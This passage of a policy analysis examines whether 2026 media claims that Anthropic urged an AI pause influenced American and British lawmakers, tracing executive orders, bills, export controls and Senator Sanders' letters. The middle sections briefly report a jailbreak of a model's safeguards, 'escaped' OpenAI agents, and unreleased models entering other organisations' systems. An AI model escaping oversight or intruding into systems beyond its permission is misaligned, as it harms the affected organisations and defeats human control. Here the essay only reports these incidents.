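| October | Reporters reveal that Anthropic is offering lawmakers its own bill | No sign of it |

The executive order came in the same week as the "pause" headlines, but it had been in preparation for weeks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that the White House had just delayed the order again and that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was privately alarmed by the slow progress. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge.

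The administration was mainly reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles doesn't usually deal with AI policy day to day but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. News about Mythos may have influenced them both, but a warning from one senior official to another is a more direct explanation.

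The White House order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also has little to do with pausing. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence and includes no request to slow down training. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order "a rehash" of proposals from a 2023 order and earlier legislation (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026).

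Timing can be misleading, as the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, shows. On 5 June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that he wanted voluntary federal testing to take account of AI that could improve itself without human intervention. Anthropic had published a post on this subject the day before, so his letter looks like a response. But *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), from his office, shows that he had already asked the administration about automated AI research and loss of control on 13 May.

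Banks also drew a very different conclusion from Anthropic's. In May he argued that America must develop AI that can do AI research before China does, and he dismissed arms-control-style agreements because he expected China to cheat. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark saw the same risk as a reason to work on verification.

In January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament's debates, he thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. So the group helped him raise the subject directly, months before the June headlines. The Lords also debated the case for a general AI regulation bill on the afternoon of 4 June, but members had already signed up to speak (Hansard, 2026).

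### Security flaws and escaped agents

The American government did restrict advanced AI eight days after Anthropic's post. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Dario Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the administration imposed export controls. Anthropic then removed both models from public use worldwide because it couldn't block only foreign users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

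The government restricted who could use two finished models, which is very different from pausing training. This account contains no indication that the officials were acting on Anthropic's post.

Lau and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also block state laws on AI model development for three years.

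Officials did begin to cite news reports during the summer, but these were about incidents. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), another letter from Banks, sent on 5 August, followed reports that unreleased models had entered other organisations' systems. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a parliamentary committee's letter of 4 September, asks the AI minister for an update and begins with OpenAI's escaped agents, an incident that "has been widely reported".

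Coverage probably helped put these incidents on the officials' agenda. But the officials were concerned about what the agents had done, and they might have responded the same way to a private briefing. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had tested Mythos and Fable before their release, so the government already knew something about the models' risks.

### More attention in September, but no slowdown

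Senators were working on AI safety legislation before Amodei published his first essay about slowing down on 12 September. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Jakub Pachocki's essay had appeared on 6 September, but the four days between it and Gold's first report left very little time to start and prepare a bill.

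Amodei's essay did get a reaction the day it was published. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted more than a slowdown and were calling for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had already announced a bill on 3 September for such a ban, so the essay can't have inspired the bill, but it gave supporters a new opportunity to argue for it.

British politicians also responded to the Anthropic researchers' warnings that month. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a multinational treaty. This is the clearest case of public warnings seeming to prompt political statements, though making a statement is much easier than producing a treaty.

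The main American policy event of the month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump published it on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Readers of the headline "Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord" (Mascellino, 2026) could therefore think the accord was specifically about AI smarter than people.

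The accord's commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Amodei had wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

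If the September essays and their coverage helped bring about the accord, they drew attention to AI safety without persuading Trump to slow AI down. The audits resemble Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, but Obernolte and Trahan had already included independent audits in their June draft. The summer's incidents could also have led the White House to act.

There is even less evidence that coverage influenced policymakers by changing what voters wanted, since there is no sign in the polls that it increased support for slowing AI.

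Anthropic also had a much more direct way to influence policy. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported in October that the company had drafted legislation. The bill would reportedly let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This power would cover the release or use of a particular model, not a pause across the whole industry. After the draft leaked, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive".

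By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills.

### Did officials repeat the claim about Anthropic?

Officials seem to have made little use of the claim that Anthropic had called for a pause. It doesn't appear in any of the letters or bill announcements from Sanders and Banks described here, or in either of two parliamentary records from the weeks after the post.

The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) contains Senator Elizabeth Warren's remarks from 11 June. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, talked about jobs, chip exports to China and AI companies' debts. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers an exchange in the House of Lords on 16 June. Members repeatedly asked about Anthropic's models, and one wanted the AI Security Institute to have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. A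 company's call for a pause would have supported that argument, but nobody mentioned one.

These documents are a tiny part of what officials said and wrote in 2026. A full search of congressional hearings and Hansard might find the claim elsewhere, but it wouldn't cover private conversations.

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had the most obvious use for the claim. He was already quoting AI leaders in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. It also quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

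The announcement thus kept the kind of condition that many June headlines left out. But the bill would halt American data centres immediately, without waiting for other countries to stop, which Hassabis and Amodei hadn't endorsed. Even an accurate quotation can therefore make a proposal seem to have more support than it does.

Sanders (2026) again got this distinction right in his 10 August letter to Sam Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, writing that leading scientists at their companies had called for "a safety mechanism—a pause button". He may have meant an open letter that TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) mentions, in which more than 1,300 tech employees asked governments to regulate the pace and safety of AI development.

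The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) reports that Sanders based his own demand for a pause on the companies' earlier promises. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause or delay if it couldn't follow its safety procedures, and 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development under certain conditions. He then told the three CEOs to "stand by your words".

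Sanders disclosed the conditions and argued that the companies had met them, writing that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold". He had some support for this, since TechSpot reports that OpenAI had just slowed the release of a model because of its "critical" hacking abilities. But OpenAI had promised to halt development until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta's promise applied only if it couldn't mitigate the risk, so Sanders would also have had to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

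He also left out that Anthropic had dropped its promise in February. The quotation is accurate, but readers of the letter would think the company was breaking a commitment still in force. He could fairly have criticised Anthropic for abandoning the promise instead.

The same promises appear in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office dated 3 September. The bill, which Sanders planned to introduce with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. People who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison. The announcement claims that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep their promises. It doesn't mention that OpenAI had said eight days earlier that it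 had paused some of its training, though Sanders might not consider that meaningful.

Sanders may have used the 2023 promise instead of the June post because the post has no sentence as quotable for his purpose as "we commit to pause".

The claim did appear in an article for people who follow policy. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that AI safety experts had long been calling for a "pause" and that Anthropic "itself did so in a recent blog post", and suggested that the government's restrictions might be that pause. A policymaker who believed him would have been wrong about both the post and the restrictions.

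The law firm Haug Partners similarly wrote in a note about the executive order that Anthropic was "calling for a global slow-down or even pause in AI development". It immediately quoted the sentence that begins "[i]f it were possible", so a careful reader could see that the company had said something weaker. The firm also presented Anthropic's post as part of the industry's reaction to the order. Amodei had responded to the order in a separate post, proposing mandatory outside testing and a government power to block high-risk releases.
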